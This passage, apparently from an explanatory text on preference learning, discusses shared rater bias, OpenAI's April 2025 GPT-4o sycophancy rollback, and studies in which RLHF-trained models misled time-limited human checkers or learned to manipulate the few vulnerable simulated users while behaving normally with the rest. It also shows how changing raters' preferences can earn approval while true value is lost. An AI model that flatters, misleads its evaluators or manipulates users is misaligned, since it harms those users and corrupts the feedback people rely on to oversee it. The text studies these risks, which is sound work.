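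No exploration rule can correct an error that all the raters share. Suppose A flatters the reader, so raters judge it as if its reward were 1.2 instead of 0.5. They now prefer A to C about 55% of the time. The data depend only on r + b, where r is a response's true reward and b is the raters' shared bias. The hypotheses that A is excellent and that A is mediocre but flattering therefore predict the same result for every comparison the learner could request, and their relative odds never change. The learner becomes certain that A is best and loses 0.5 of true reward every time it shows A instead of C. To find the mistake, it would need another kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code in an answer or a careful check by an expert.

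### When the model influences its raters

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

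The trial couldn't easily expose the problem because it also relied on users' approval. The testers' doubts were the independent evidence, and OpenAI later said it should have given them more weight. The episode shows that users rewarded flattery, but it doesn't show that flattery changed what they wanted.

However, a policy can change how accurately people judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers under a time limit. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems, although the model had not improved at the tasks. A rater's reliability here depends on the policy, whereas the models above treat it as a fixed property of the rater.

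Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. This would barely show in an average over all users. Real people may be easier or harder to manipulate than the simulated ones.

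Lasting changes in preference make regret hard to define. Suppose raters start out valuing A at 0.5 and C at 1.0, but value A by another 0.001 each time they see it. After 500 showings, A has caught up with C. From then on, a learner that always shows A has no regret by current preferences, but still loses 0.5 per round by the original ones. Over more than about 1,000 rounds, always showing A earns more total approval than always showing C. A bandit learner would change preferences this way only by accident, because it doesn't plan for the effects of its choices on later rounds. A system trained to maximise approval over months of conversation could learn to change them to earn more approval.

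Existing theory accounts for only some of the ways preferences can change. Even the general preference model that Wu and colleagues use assumes a fixed preference probability for each pair of responses. Adversarial duelling bandits allow preferences to change, and a learner can cope with slow changes by discarding old comparisons. But adversarial regret usually compares the learner with a fixed response, judged by the preferences that actually occurred. If showing response A made people like it, this comparison misses that showing C instead would have led to different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that people often form a preference only when asked, so even their original preferences may not be a firm benchmark.
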